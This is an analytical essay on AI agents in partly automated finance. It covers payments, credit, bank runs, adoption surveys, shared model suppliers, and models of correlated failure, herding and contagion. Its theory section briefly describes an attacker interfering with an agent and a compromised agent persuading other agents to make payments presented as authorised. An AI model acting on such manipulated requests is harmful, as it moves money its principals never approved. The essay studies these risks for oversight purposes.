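# AI agents in partly automated finance: correlated failures, herding and the limits of human control

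## The hypothesis and the financial machinery it concerns

In finance, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as payments or trades under authority delegated by a person or firm. Banks, payment companies and their business customers have begun to give these agents work that clerks, traders and treasurers used to do. People have mostly kept authority over this work. They approve the larger actions, can stop the system, and answer to customers, courts and supervisors when something goes wrong.

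A company's treasury department, which manages its cash, might run an agent of this kind. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and pays suppliers all night, at perhaps two payments a minute. The treasurer, who has the authority to stop it, starts work at nine. Half an hour after midnight, a supplier's billing system changes the layout of its reminders, and the agent starts to treat reminders as new bills and pay them again. By nine it has made about a thousand payments, an unknown share of them duplicates, and the money is in accounts that the company does not control. One company can survive this error, but several hundred could make it at once if their treasury software were built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which many firms build their own systems) and they all received the new reminders on the same night.

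The transition-zone hypothesis generalises from cases like this one. The transition zone is the state in which AI carries out most financial operations while people keep the authority to approve, halt and answer for them. According to the hypothesis, this mixed state has failure modes of its own, for reasons that form a chain:

1. Operations run at machine speed.
2. Authority stays at human speed.
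3. The models in use are alike, because many firms rely on the same few (a model monoculture).
4. Money, once moved, is hard to recover.
5. Therefore small faults can become system-wide ones.

The main difficulty with the hypothesis is that all four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. A duplicate payment, for example, leaves suppliers with more cash, and many would simply send it back. For a fault to grow, its losses have to exceed the cash and capital that firms hold against surprises, or it has to stop somebody else from paying what they owe. Trade writing tends to skip this step. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* goes from an agent that repeats flawed decisions to "a systemic event" within one sentence.

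The hypothesis also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that certain dangers happen to be present while finance is partly automated. The strong reading is that partial automation is riskier than either full automation or none, because an all-human system makes slow and varied mistakes and a fully automated one would at least have checks as fast as its payments, while a partly automated system combines fast mistakes with slow checks. More human approval is a plausible remedy if the weak reading is right, but on the strong reading the slow human step is part of the problem.

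The term "transition zone" has no settled source or formal definition in the financial literature. The closest worked-out version is in Brunnermeier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a working outline for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026. He writes of "transition dynamics" and attributes the danger to what he calls asymmetric understanding, meaning that AI agents can predict people better than people can predict the agents. The gap in the treasury is one of speed, which a night shift would narrow without helping people understand the agents. Brunnermeier presents his argument as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and he expects the advantages of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

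Two sets of slides contain similar ideas. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists four systemic vulnerabilities, including a model monoculture and supervision that stays human while private AI optimises against the rulebook. Korinek (2025), in an invited speech published by the European Systemic Risk Board, imagined a human economy and an agent economy developing in parallel and predicted that the next crash would come from the agent economy.

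Finance has not reached the transition zone as defined here, since AI agents do not yet carry out most operations. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, write that adoption in payments is early and limited. But the mixed state could last a long time once it arrives. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, considers "bounded autonomy", in which agents work within limits that people set, the most plausible near-term equilibrium. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also expects no overnight move to full automation. The law makes a long mixed state more likely too, because somebody has to answer for the payments however good the software becomes. The advocacy group Better Markets points out that an AI system cannot be an "agent" in the legal sense, with duties and intentions of its own, so the company that gave it authority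 carries the liability.

### From instruction to settlement

A payment begins as an instruction, such as to pay a supplier 10,000 euros from a particular account. In authorisation, the payer's bank checks that the instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, that the account holds enough money, and that no limit, fraud rule or sanctions list blocks the payment. In clearing, the banks exchange the details and work out what each owes the other, often by netting many payments into a single sum. In settlement, the banks transfer that sum, commonly between their accounts at the central bank. Real-time gross settlement systems, which carry most large payments, settle each payment individually without netting.

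Settlement finality is the point after which a payment cannot legally be undone. The payer can then recover the money only if the recipient sends it back in a new payment, willingly or under a court order. The payer's protection depends on the payment method. Card networks let a customer dispute a purchase weeks afterwards, while a company that wires money to the wrong account usually has no comparable right. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that errors may be difficult or impossible to reverse after finality. They also list the opposite problem, which arises on distributed ledgers (the shared transaction records behind crypto assets) whose settlement no statute recognises. There, an insolvency could reopen payments that both sides thought were finished.

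Agents change the start of this sequence. In older systems, each payment traces back to an explicit instruction from the account holder. An agent instead works out individual payments itself under a mandate, a standing permission that sets its scope, limits and conditions. Davidovic and Tourpe propose keeping this adaptive work in a separate layer above fixed rules for authorisation and settlement. They present this as a design principle, and not every existing system follows it.

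Such a separation would stop an agent from paying an unapproved recipient or exceeding its limit, but it would do little about the duplicate invoices. Each duplicate passes every check because the supplier is on the approved list, the amount is normal and the account has funds. Fixed rules can establish that a payment is permitted, but not whether the company owes the money, which is the judgement the company delegated to the agent.

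Payments can also cause trouble even when each one is correct. Banks in a gross settlement system fund part of their outgoing payments with incoming money. If agents at many firms choose the same hour to pay, or all hold back to save cash, many firms need funds at the same time and payments queue. Davidovic and Tourpe count this among the main systemic risks of agents in payments.

### How a lender decides

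A credit decision turns on a score, a limit and a price. The score is an estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. The limit caps how much the borrower may draw. The price, mostly the interest rate, has to cover the lender's own funding and running costs plus the expected loss, which lenders calculate as

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed.

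A loan of 10,000 euros with a 2% chance of default within the year and a 60% loss on default has an expected loss of 120 euros, or 1.2 percentage points of interest. If the true chance of default is 4%, the expected loss is 240 euros and the lender has charged too little. Competition usually exposes this mistake, because rivals with better credit scores charge the riskier borrowers more, leaving them to the lender that undercharges. If all the lenders use the same faulty score, they all undercharge the same borrowers, and competition doesn't expose the error.

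*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) distinguishes agents by how much they may do in this process. An agent may retrieve credit data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or approve, deny and price loans by itself. One underlying model could do all of these, but what the lender must later be able to show depends on the agent's role. A reviewer still makes the decision when the agent only summarises a file. If the agent refuses the loan itself, it has to leave enough of a record for the lender to explain and audit the refusal.

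Bad lending decisions often take months or years to come to light, so human speed is less of a handicap in lending than in payments. Credit limits are the exception, because a lender that cuts credit lines overnight can leave a sound company unable to pay wages the next morning.

### Why banks are open to runs

Banks make loans that take years to be repaid and fund them largely with deposits that can be withdrawn at any time. Suppose a solvent bank holds 10 in cash and 90 in loans, funded by 92 in deposits and 8 of its owners' capital. If withdrawals exceed its cash, it must sell loans quickly, at 80% of their value. If depositors withdraw 30, the bank pays out its cash and sells loans worth 25 to raise the remaining 20. It loses 5, which its capital absorbs. If they withdraw 50, it must sell loans worth 50 to raise 40, and the loss of 10 exceeds its capital, so it fails. In this example,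 the bank fails if depositors withdraw more than 42.

A depositor who expects the others to stay should therefore stay, and one who expects more than 42 to leave should leave first. This is the logic of a deposit run, a mass withdrawal by people who fear that others will withdraw first or that the bank will fail. Mint's opinion column *Recall Black Monday?* notes that acting before the crowd can be rational even for someone who views the facts calmly. Deposit insurance removes much of households' motive to run, but company treasuries often hold far more than the insured amount.

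The treasury agent may reduce depositors' inertia. Davidovic and Tourpe cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that agents will continuously sweep money into higher-yielding accounts, ending the "inertia dividend" that banks earn from customers who don't move their money. The same inertia slows a bank run, because some depositors have not yet read the news and others wait until Monday to act.

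### What agents add to older automation

Financial firms automated decisions long before language models existed. In the 1980s American Express used a program called Authorizer's Assistant, which applied fixed "if–then" rules to credit authorisation. In the 1990s firms began using neural networks to score card transactions for fraud. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, people still started the payments throughout this period. Gong describes the wider history as a move from automating rules to automating predictions, and then to automating whole workflows, in which one system gathers information, weighs it, forms a plan and sometimes carries it out.

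A fixed-rule program returns the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read its rules. The language models inside most current agents generate text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can produce different results. But they can handle an invoice in a layout that no programmer foresaw, which is why a treasury would want an agent that uses them. Brunnermeier uses the word "agent" for a role, covering any system that acts with delegated authority, including trading programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a stated reward. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) adds that an agent need not be a legal party to anything. Its output matters as soon as it can influence assets, limits, prices or approvals.

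AI agents bring discretion to finance, meaning that they choose what to do in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Speed is not new, since algorithms have for decades traded faster than people can follow.

### Degrees of human control

Gong distinguishes what an agent proposes from what reaches the market. Approvals, limits and supervisory checks filter the agent's proposals, so two firms with identical agents can behave quite differently. Human involvement in this filtering comes in three degrees.

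The tightest form of control requires a person to approve each action before the agent takes it, which slows the agent to the reviewer's pace. If each approval takes twenty seconds, a thousand payments take more than five and a half hours to approve.

In one form of human oversight, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. This works only if the person is awake, recognises the fault, and acts before settlement. The usual tool is a kill switch, which shuts the automated system off altogether.

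**Reviewing afterwards.** A person examines what the agent did and corrects its instructions. This can prevent later mistakes, but it does not reverse payments that have already settled.

Firms combine these, usually through an approval threshold, the size or risk above which a human must authorise an action. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has recommended human involvement in transactions above set thresholds, out of concern that staff may not notice a problem or may intervene too late. The recommendation is not binding. A threshold catches one very large payment but misses a thousand duplicates that each fall below it. A circuit breaker, which halts an activity automatically when a measure crosses a set level, could catch the duplicates if the firm had set it to count payments per hour.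 It needs no human to trigger the halt, so it falls outside all three degrees.

The control a company has on paper can differ from the control it has in practice. The company in the example would say that its treasurer watches the agent, but she doesn't start watching until nine in the morning, so the agent's overnight actions are reviewed only afterwards.

There is some evidence that supervision matters. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* sorted 203 financial AI incidents from 1998 to 2025 by degree of automation and found that failures were 5.76 times as likely to cause harm in highly automated systems as in human-supervised ones (confidence interval 1.53 to 8.37). The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the incidents were sorted by keyword and the database includes only those that someone noticed and reported. Harm within an incident is also little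 evidence of how harm spreads from one firm to another.

### Correlated failure, herding and propagation

Three different events can all look like "the system failing at once", and people who write about AI in finance often run them together.

In a correlated failure, many firms make the same error at the same time, as when the several hundred treasuries all pay the reminders twice. The cause is a common shock, which is one fault or event that hits many institutions because they share a model, supplier or data source. The treasuries do not influence one another. Evidence for correlated failure comes from testing whether different firms' systems fail on the same inputs.

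Herding is many participants taking the same action at the same time, by imitation or because they reason alike. It can happen without any error. If every treasury agent in a country reads the same worrying report about a bank and moves its company's deposits that evening, the bank will have failed by morning, even though each agent may have served its own company well. Sharing a model does not guarantee herding. In simulations of mutual fund withdrawals by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reported in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew together, while language-model agents struggled to coordinate when the fund's prospects were middling. Error rates do not measure herding, so studying it requires observing how agents respond to each other or to common news.

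Propagation occurs when one firm's error causes failures at other firms. For example, a company's agent drains its account by making duplicate payments, so the company misses a payment to a supplier that needed the money, and the supplier then misses its own loan instalment. The other firms may use entirely different software, or none. The spread depends on who owes money to whom and how much cash each firm holds in reserve.

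Gong proposes a measure of how alike agents' actions are. For N participants with executed actions q, it is the average correlation over all pairs:

ρ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ corr(qᵢ, qⱼ), summed over every pair i < j.

A high ρ is a useful warning, but it doesn't distinguish between correlated failure, herding and a sensible common response to real news, since all three raise it. Propagation can happen with ρ near zero, because the company that overpays and the supplier that goes unpaid are doing different things. To demonstrate propagation, an investigator has to trace how one firm's mistake led to the next firm's loss. A list of firms that got into trouble on the same day is not enough, since a common shock would produce the same list.

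## Surveys and official reports: how far AI agents already handle money

About half of the financial firms in a recent global survey were at least trying out AI agents, but there is far less evidence of agents that can move money. The known examples mostly make tiny payments or work with a sum that a customer has set aside. Customers and people impersonating them also use agents to deal with banks, and surveys of banks' own software don't cover these agents. As of late 2026, only a few parts of finance are in the transition zone.

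### What firms report about themselves

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator for finance, surveyed UK firms about their use of AI in 2024. Over half of the AI uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making, and very few were fully autonomous. However, automated decision-making includes much more than AI agents. A fraud model that blocks a card payment makes an automated decision, but it doesn't plan and can't start a payment.

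For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026 and asked directly about agents. The sample included 352 financial firms: 203 fintechs (newer, technology-based companies) and 149 banks, insurers and other traditional institutions. The rest were AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 52% reported "active adoption" of agentic AI, which includes 29% that were piloting it and 23% that had reached one of the two most advanced stages, labelled scaling and transforming.

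The term "active adoption" overstates how widely firms use agentic AI, because more than half of the 52% it covers are only running pilots. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the results, describes the same 52% as "already experimenting" with agentic AI, which understates adoption among the 23% that are past the pilot stage.

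The Centre defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives by carrying out a sequence of actions autonomously. Such a system splits a goal into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases, and changes its approach based on the results. A programming assistant that writes and tests code fits this definition as well as the treasury agent does. Financial firms have taken AI furthest in software development, where 42% report full deployment.

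The 52% covers agents for every purpose, but the Centre's counts for AI in general give some idea of where those agents are likely to be. It found 273 firms using AI, at pilot stage or beyond, to automate internal processes and 255 using it in software development. Fewer used it to monitor payments (155), for trading and portfolio intelligence (106), or in treasury and asset and liability management (76). Since these counts include every kind of AI, at most 76 of the firms that answered had an agent in treasury, and some of those presumably use AI only to forecast cash needs.

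There are also reasons to doubt the 23%. Among the firms that reported scaling or transforming with agents, the Centre could sort 81 by overall AI maturity, and 34 of these described their overall use of AI as no further along than piloting. The two answers are hard to reconcile unless firms read the labels differently or had one small agent in mind. All the answers are self-assessments, usually from senior staff who may have championed the technology.

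Participation was voluntary, and the Centre warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond and that smaller institutions make up a relatively high share of the sample. Only 19 of the 352 firms had more than 50,000 employees, so the survey provides little evidence about the very large banks that handle much of the world's money. Among traditional institutions, 23% had deployed agents, 24% were piloting them and 53% were doing neither. Adoption has probably risen since the survey closed in January.

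The Centre cites a 2026 industry survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA that found roughly the same level of deployment, with 21% of financial institutions having put agents into production. But only 42% were "using or assessing" agentic AI. Because that category includes firms that are only assessing agents, it should be larger than the Cambridge figure of 52%, so the two surveys must differ in whom they asked or in what respondents counted as an agent. I would put more weight on the finding that about a fifth have deployed something they call an agent than on either of the larger numbers.

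Vendors' answers show how much freedom the available products allow. The Centre classed 143 vendors by the most autonomous setting they offer:

- 21% sell AI that only makes recommendations.
- 29% sell AI that acts once a person has approved.
- 26% sell AI that acts while a person can intervene.
- 24% sell AI that works with no person involved.

A bank may buy a product with a fully autonomous setting and never use that setting. The Centre's examples of tasks suited to high autonomy are monitoring transactions and sorting alerts, neither of which involves sending payments.

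None of these percentages measures how much money an agent could move before anyone checked it. For a payment agent, a rough upper limit is

unchecked exposure = largest payment allowed without approval × payments per hour × hours until someone looks,

capped by the money and credit available in the account. Suppose the treasury agent has an approval threshold of 10,000 euros. At 120 payments an hour, over the eight and a half hours between the fault and the treasurer's arrival, it could send out 10.2 million euros. A bank that ran such an agent would count once in the Cambridge survey, the same as a bank whose only agent tidies up spreadsheets.

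### Where an agent's authority enters a payment

Davidovic and Tourpe offer a better way to tell these two banks apart. They separate an agent's adaptive work from fixed rules using three layers, and the agent has a different role in each.

In the intent and orchestration layer, the agent turns a goal into a proposed payment. Their example is a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on a topic when it becomes available, on any platform, at the best price. The agent works out where to look, compares the sellers and puts together an order. Nearly all of the agent's discretion belongs in this layer, where nothing it does moves money.

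The agent has to prove its authority at the control and authorisation layer. Under one new standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, it does this with a digitally signed mandate that also identifies the agent. The layer uses fixed rules to check the proposed payment against the mandate, and also runs the usual authorisation checks. A proposal that passes becomes an authorised instruction; otherwise it is rejected or returned to the agent for revision.

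The settlement layer then carries out the instruction exactly as it arrived, and the agent has no authority there. Davidovic and Tourpe accept that agents could do limited settlement work, such as reconciling records, but would keep agents out to protect legal certainty.

An agent that only drafts proposals for a bank clerk to approve works in the first of these layers and has no power to pay. Once the bank accepts a mandate in place of the clerk's approval, the agent can spend money, even though its software may be the same.

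Davidovic and Tourpe describe the control layer as strictly rule-based, with AI models informing its decisions but not making them. Yet they also describe a Visa tool that scores payments between bank accounts in milliseconds to approve, decline or flag them automatically. If a learned score can decide whether a payment goes through, AI is already part of authorisation. Stopping or releasing other people's payments is different from starting one, but a fault in the AI could still hold up a lot of money.

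Payment law has not fully adapted to AI agents. Most payment regimes still require an authorised instruction for each payment order, and Davidovic and Tourpe regard consent and liability under a mandate as open questions.

### Agents that already pay and trade

Big technology companies have begun to let agents handle shopping. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites, and in January 2026 Google launched a common standard for agent shopping, with a checkout inside its search engine and its Gemini assistant. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, most such products still mainly help people find and compare goods, and a person typically reviews and finalises the purchase. This is the tightest form of human control, and the sums involved are fairly small.

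Payments without a person's approval are more common in crypto. *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, an article on the German news site BTC-ECHO, cites the analysis firm Chainalysis's count of more than 138 million transactions that AI systems triggered over x402. This protocol, from the crypto exchange Coinbase, lets software include payment in its request for an online service. Most of the transactions were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models.

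The 138 million payments may not add up to a large sum. If the average payment were ten US cents, the total would be 13.8 million dollars, not much more than the treasury agent could send out in a single night. The count may also include older kinds of automation, because a blockchain records which wallet paid but not whether a language model or an ordinary script made the decision. So x402 is good evidence that machine-to-machine payment works at high volume, but it does little to show that agents control much money.

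Retail customers can also hand an agent larger sums. The US broker Robinhood offers "agentic accounts", which, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, while the customer bears the risk. Because the funds are separate, an agent without access to borrowed money can lose only what is in the account, even if nobody checks its trades. In February, the crypto payments company MoonPay launched a similar product, in which users fund a wallet and agents then use it on their own. These products open partly automated finance to ordinary investors, but it is still unclear how many people use them and with how much money.

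Professional traders seem to rely mostly on older kinds of automation. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech in Milan on 16 November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said that, to his knowledge, firms do not yet use generative AI to trade autonomously at scale, according to the news site Infobae. This is one official's impression rather than a systematic count, though a Federal Reserve governor is more likely than most people to have heard if firms were doing so.

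### Agents that banks cannot identify

Barr's speech also contained the most direct official evidence that agents are reaching ordinary bank accounts. According to Infobae, he said that large banks already encounter AI agents attempting operations in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot establish whether an agent is genuine or whether the customer consented. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported this more cautiously, saying banks "may be unable to confirm" that an agent has the customer's authority. Barr named no banks and did not say how many incidents there had been. His account also does not establish that any agent completed a payment.

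These agents belong to other people, so a bank with none of its own could deal with them every day and still truthfully tell the Cambridge researchers that it had not adopted the technology. I therefore think adoption surveys of financial firms probably understate how much of finance is exposed to agents, even if they overstate how many firms have seriously deployed them.

The three-layer scheme helps to explain the difficulty. A bank can check the signed mandate that an agent presents, but if a customer gives an assistant their password, the bank sees a correct login and no mandate. It would see much the same thing if a criminal gave a stolen password to an agent, or if the customer's own assistant went beyond what the customer wanted. The bank can block all three, which annoys paying customers, or let all three through.

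In the hypothesis, people keep the authority to stop the system but act too slowly to use it. In Barr's slightly different case, the bank may have plenty of time to stop a transfer but not know whether it should, so a faster kill switch wouldn't help.

Barr also warned that even properly authorised agents could speed up bank runs, though banks have not reported this happening. In the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report, published three days before the speech, 87% of the contacts surveyed cited AI as a salient risk. According to CNA, their concerns were cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure is not evidence that agents are moving money.

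### Shared model and cloud suppliers

For agents to cause a common shock, many firms have to depend on the same thing. Here the Cambridge survey is more informative, because a firm can name its suppliers more reliably than it can grade its own maturity. Among the financial firms that answered, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, while only 5% used no foundation model at all. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also breaks the figures down by type of firm:

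| Supplier | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (models) | 85% | 64% |
| Google (models) | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic (models) | 42% | 24% |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | 57% | 29% |
| Microsoft Azure (cloud) | 19% | 43% |
| Google Cloud (cloud) | 28% | 19% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because firms could name several providers. Firms that used foundation models named nearly three of the ten listed providers on average. They may keep the extra providers as backups, or they may use different models for different tasks, in which case each provider failure would stop a task.

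Two financial firms picked at random from the survey would have about a 58% chance of both using OpenAI. This is a large overlap in suppliers, but it does not establish that the firms' systems behave alike. OpenAI sells several models, and firms give them different instructions and data. Two banks that use the same model to draft emails have no reason to send payments at the same moment. The overlap in suppliers could also be larger than it appears, because a bank may not know which model is inside the software it buys.

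Cloud computing is concentrated too. By the Centre's count, the three largest providers serve more than 80% of the financial firms. An outage at Amazon would hit fintechs hardest, and one at Microsoft would hit traditional institutions hardest, although 35% of those institutions also run systems on their own premises or a local cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply models as well as computing power, so a firm that gets both from one company has less of a fallback than someone reading its list of contracts might think.

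To tell a harmless overlap from a dangerous one, regulators would need to know which firms depend on which suppliers. The Centre found that only a fraction of regulators collect data on the third-party AI that the institutions they supervise depend on, and that nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

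## Theory: why similar models fail together

Two firms that buy from the same AI supplier share a risk only if their agents fail on the same occasions. Correlation measures how strongly these failures coincide, and its size determines whether errors average out across many agents.

### Errors that do not average out

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a treasury agent, and every agent has a 1% chance of mishandling its payments on any given night. On average ten agents fail per night, but the number varies far more if the failures are connected. For N agents that each fail with probability p, the variance of the share that fails is

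p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r],

where r is the correlation between the failures of any two agents. It is 0 if one agent's failure gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. The first term in the brackets comes from each agent's individual luck and shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second comes from pairs of agents failing together, and it grows towards r.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly how far a typical night lies from the average. With r = 0 it is about 0.3 percentage points, so nearly every night brings between 4 and 16 failures. With r = 0.2 it is about 4.5 points, or 45 agents. Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 points at r = 0, but only from 4.46 to 4.45 points at r = 0.2. At r = 0.2, the failure rate varies at least as much as it would with five independent agents, however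 many agents there are.

Two populations of 1,000 agents can also have the same p and the same r but very different worst nights. In one, no agent fails on 20 nights out of 21, and on the remaining night each agent has a 21% chance of failing, so about 210 fail. In the other, about eight agents fail on an ordinary night, and on one night in 500 all 1,000 fail. Both have a p of about 1% and an r of about 0.2. Banks and suppliers might cope with 210 companies in trouble every three weeks and still be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general result that, with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together.

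### One agent's harm and the shared floor

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn this statistical point into a theory of financial risk. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Its first chapter covers a single agent and adapts the lender's formula for expected loss:

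expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

The probability of at least one harmful action before a person reviews the work is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before the review. Severity is the size of the harm times the share of it that nobody can recover. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call the blast radius, is how many accounts, records or euros the action can affect.

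In the simulation, a customer-service agent takes 12 steps per session. In a normal session, the chance of a harmful action at each step, h, is 0.4%, so the chance of at least one is 4.7%. If an attacker interferes, h rises to 18% and the chance of at least one to 91%. The recoverable share of the harm also falls from 85% to 25%, and reach grows two and a half times. By the formula, expected harm is then about 240 times the normal level. Because the three factors worsen together, multiplying their averages underestimates expected harm. In the simulation, that method gives $838 per session, while the true average is $1,775.

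Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps almost doubles the chance of a harmful action when h is small, to 9.2% for 24 steps. They incorrectly write that the chance more than doubles.

The second chapter moves to many agents built on one foundation model. Each agent's loss has an individual part and a part from a common shock, such as a bad model update, that hits all of them. Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches a floor:

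floor = size of the shock × probability of the shock ÷ share of cases counted as worst + average individual loss.

The formula holds as long as the probability of the shock is no greater than the share of cases counted as worst. Suppose a shared fault occurs on 0.5% of nights and costs each company 100,000 euros, while individual mistakes cost each company an average of 200 euros a night. Over the worst 1% of nights, the average loss per company approaches 100,000 × 0.005 ÷ 0.01 + 200 = 50,200 euros, compared with 200 euros without the shared fault.

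The theorem assumes from the start that one fault reaches every agent, so its result is less surprising than it may sound. It is useful in practice because it shows what would lower the floor. If the same companies were spread evenly over four models with independent faults, the figure would be about 25,600 euros, although some fault would occur on about four times as many nights. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that limiting shared dependence in advance works where monitoring does not, at least for irreversible harm.

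In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 256 agents, sharing a model reduces the benefit of diversification but does not eliminate it. To cover losses in 99% of cases, a single agent needs $2,245, while 256 independent agents need $153 each and 256 agents on a shared model need $782 each. The shared-model figure is about five times the independent one, but still about two-thirds less than a single agent needs. Nagaraj and Lee therefore overstate their result when they write that such a group earns "zero diversification credit", which would be true only if the agents' losses were perfectly correlated.

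### Faults that spread, and agents that defer

A fault can also pass from agent to agent, for example when one writes a corrupted supplier record into a database that others read. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent is linked to an average of c others, and a fault crosses each link with probability q. The branching ratio, cq, is the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes the fault.

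Suppose each agent has four links. If q is 0.2, the branching ratio is 0.8, and a fault that starts in one agent dies out after reaching about five. If q is 0.3, the ratio is 1.2 and the fault can take off. The share S of all agents that it then reaches solves

S = 1 − e^(−1.2 × S),

which gives 31%. The chance that a fault starting in a random agent takes off is also 31%. The threshold is a ratio of one, so a modest rise in q can turn an incident at five companies into one at more than 300 out of 1,000.

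Failures can also spread by persuasion when agents can message each other. A compromised agent may ask another to make a payment and present the request as authorised. Nagaraj and Lee add the branching ratios of the two routes. With 0.8 for technical faults and 0.4 for persuasion, the total is 1.2, so a group of agents that looked safe on a technical audit is over the threshold of one. The addition is valid only if an agent that was persuaded to act can then pass on the technical fault as well. If it can pass on only the persuasion, at least one ratio must exceed one by itself for the group to be over the threshold, and in this example neither does.

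The model links agents at random, which describes finance poorly because a few large banks deal with nearly everyone. For the same average number of links, such hubs help a fault to spread, so a branching ratio calculated this way may understate the risk. The model also covers only faults that pass from one agent to another. It leaves out losses passed on through missed payments, as when a supplier who has not been paid misses a loan instalment, even though the supplier's software may be working correctly.

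The last mechanism is deference. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, perhaps because it treats their behaviour as a sign of what is normal. Each agent's response feeds into the others', and the average harm becomes

average harm without deference ÷ (1 − λ).

If the average loss would have been 100 euros and λ is 0.5, the agents add 50 euros, then 25, and so on, bringing the total to 200. At λ = 0.8 the total is 500. The multiplier also applies to the floor, so λ = 0.5 would double the earlier figure of 50,200 euros to 100,400. Without a common shock, however, a constant λ only raises the average loss, and in a large group the loss stays steady from night to night.

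That changes if agents defer more under stress. If companies all use different models and each company's individual errors cost it 200 euros a night, each loses 250 euros on calm nights, with λ = 0.2, and 1,000 euros on stressed nights, with λ = 0.8. Using different models does not prevent the larger losses from falling on the same nights, because the companies share the stressful nights and their agents all defer more then. Nagaraj and Lee call this rise in deference under stress a conjecture and write that no experiment has tested it.

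They also call all their parameters illustrative and describe calibration as the central problem they leave unsolved. The theorems therefore establish what would happen if a common shock existed or a branching ratio exceeded one. Nobody has yet measured the branching ratio among real payment agents, so it could be 0.1 or 3.

### When every lender uses the same model

Firms may use a shared model even if it is dangerous. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) explains why, using the example of employers who rank job candidates. Each employer can gain from a more accurate shared algorithm while the employers together make worse choices.

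The same trap can arise in lending. Imagine two lenders and 100 sound applicants. Half apply to each lender first, and anyone rejected then applies to the other. Each lender has its own model, which wrongly rejects 20% of sound applicants, and the two models' mistakes are independent. A vendor then offers both lenders a model that wrongly rejects only 10%.

| | Loans by lender A | Loans by lender B | Rejected by both |
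|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their own models | 48 | 48 | 4 |
| Only A buys the new model | 54 | 44 | 2 |
| Both buy the new model | 45 | 45 | 10 |

Lender A does better by buying, whatever B does. If B keeps its own model, A makes 54 loans by buying instead of 48, and if B buys, A makes 45 instead of 44. B faces the same choice, so both buy, and each ends up with 45 loans instead of 48. The number of sound applicants with no loan rises from 4 to 10.

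The trap arises only if the shared model is much better than the alternatives. If the lenders' own models wrongly rejected 15% instead of 20%, a lender would gain by keeping its own model and lending to good borrowers that its rival turned away.

If ten lenders use different models that each wrongly reject 20% of sound applicants, and the models' errors are independent, about one sound applicant in ten million would be rejected by all ten. If the lenders all use the shared model, one in ten would be rejected by all of them, and a rejected applicant would gain nothing by applying to the others.

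An experiment on hiring gives an idea of where real models fall between these extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models score 60 résumés against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent choices would have left out 0.3%, and a single shared ranking 75%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes don't explain all of these rejections.

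The same experiment found an advantage to monoculture. When each simulated firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job got one they liked better if all firms used the same model. Peng and Garg had predicted this in 2024, reasoning that an applicant whom one firm wants can then choose among offers from many. Similarly, a borrower whom every lender approves can take the cheapest loan. The benefit to applicants as a whole probably carries over less well to lending, because an employer with a vacancy moves on to the next candidate, while a lender that rejects someone may just lend less.

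### How often different models make the same mistake

Chen directly measured r, the correlation between models' errors in the variance formula, by recording which models got each test question wrong. The last column below shows the formula's result for 1,000 agents with a 1% error rate, using his correlations.

| Models and test | r | Standard deviation of the failing share |
|---|---|---|
| 52 models, multiple-choice science | 0.25 | 5.0 points |
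| 18 models, programming | 0.27 | 5.2 points |
| 15 models, hard multiple-choice questions | 0.38 | 6.1 points |
| 15 models, mixture of easier tests | 0.46 | 6.8 points |
| 67 models, mathematics | 0.53 | 7.2 points |
| One model sampled repeatedly | 0.80 | 8.9 points |

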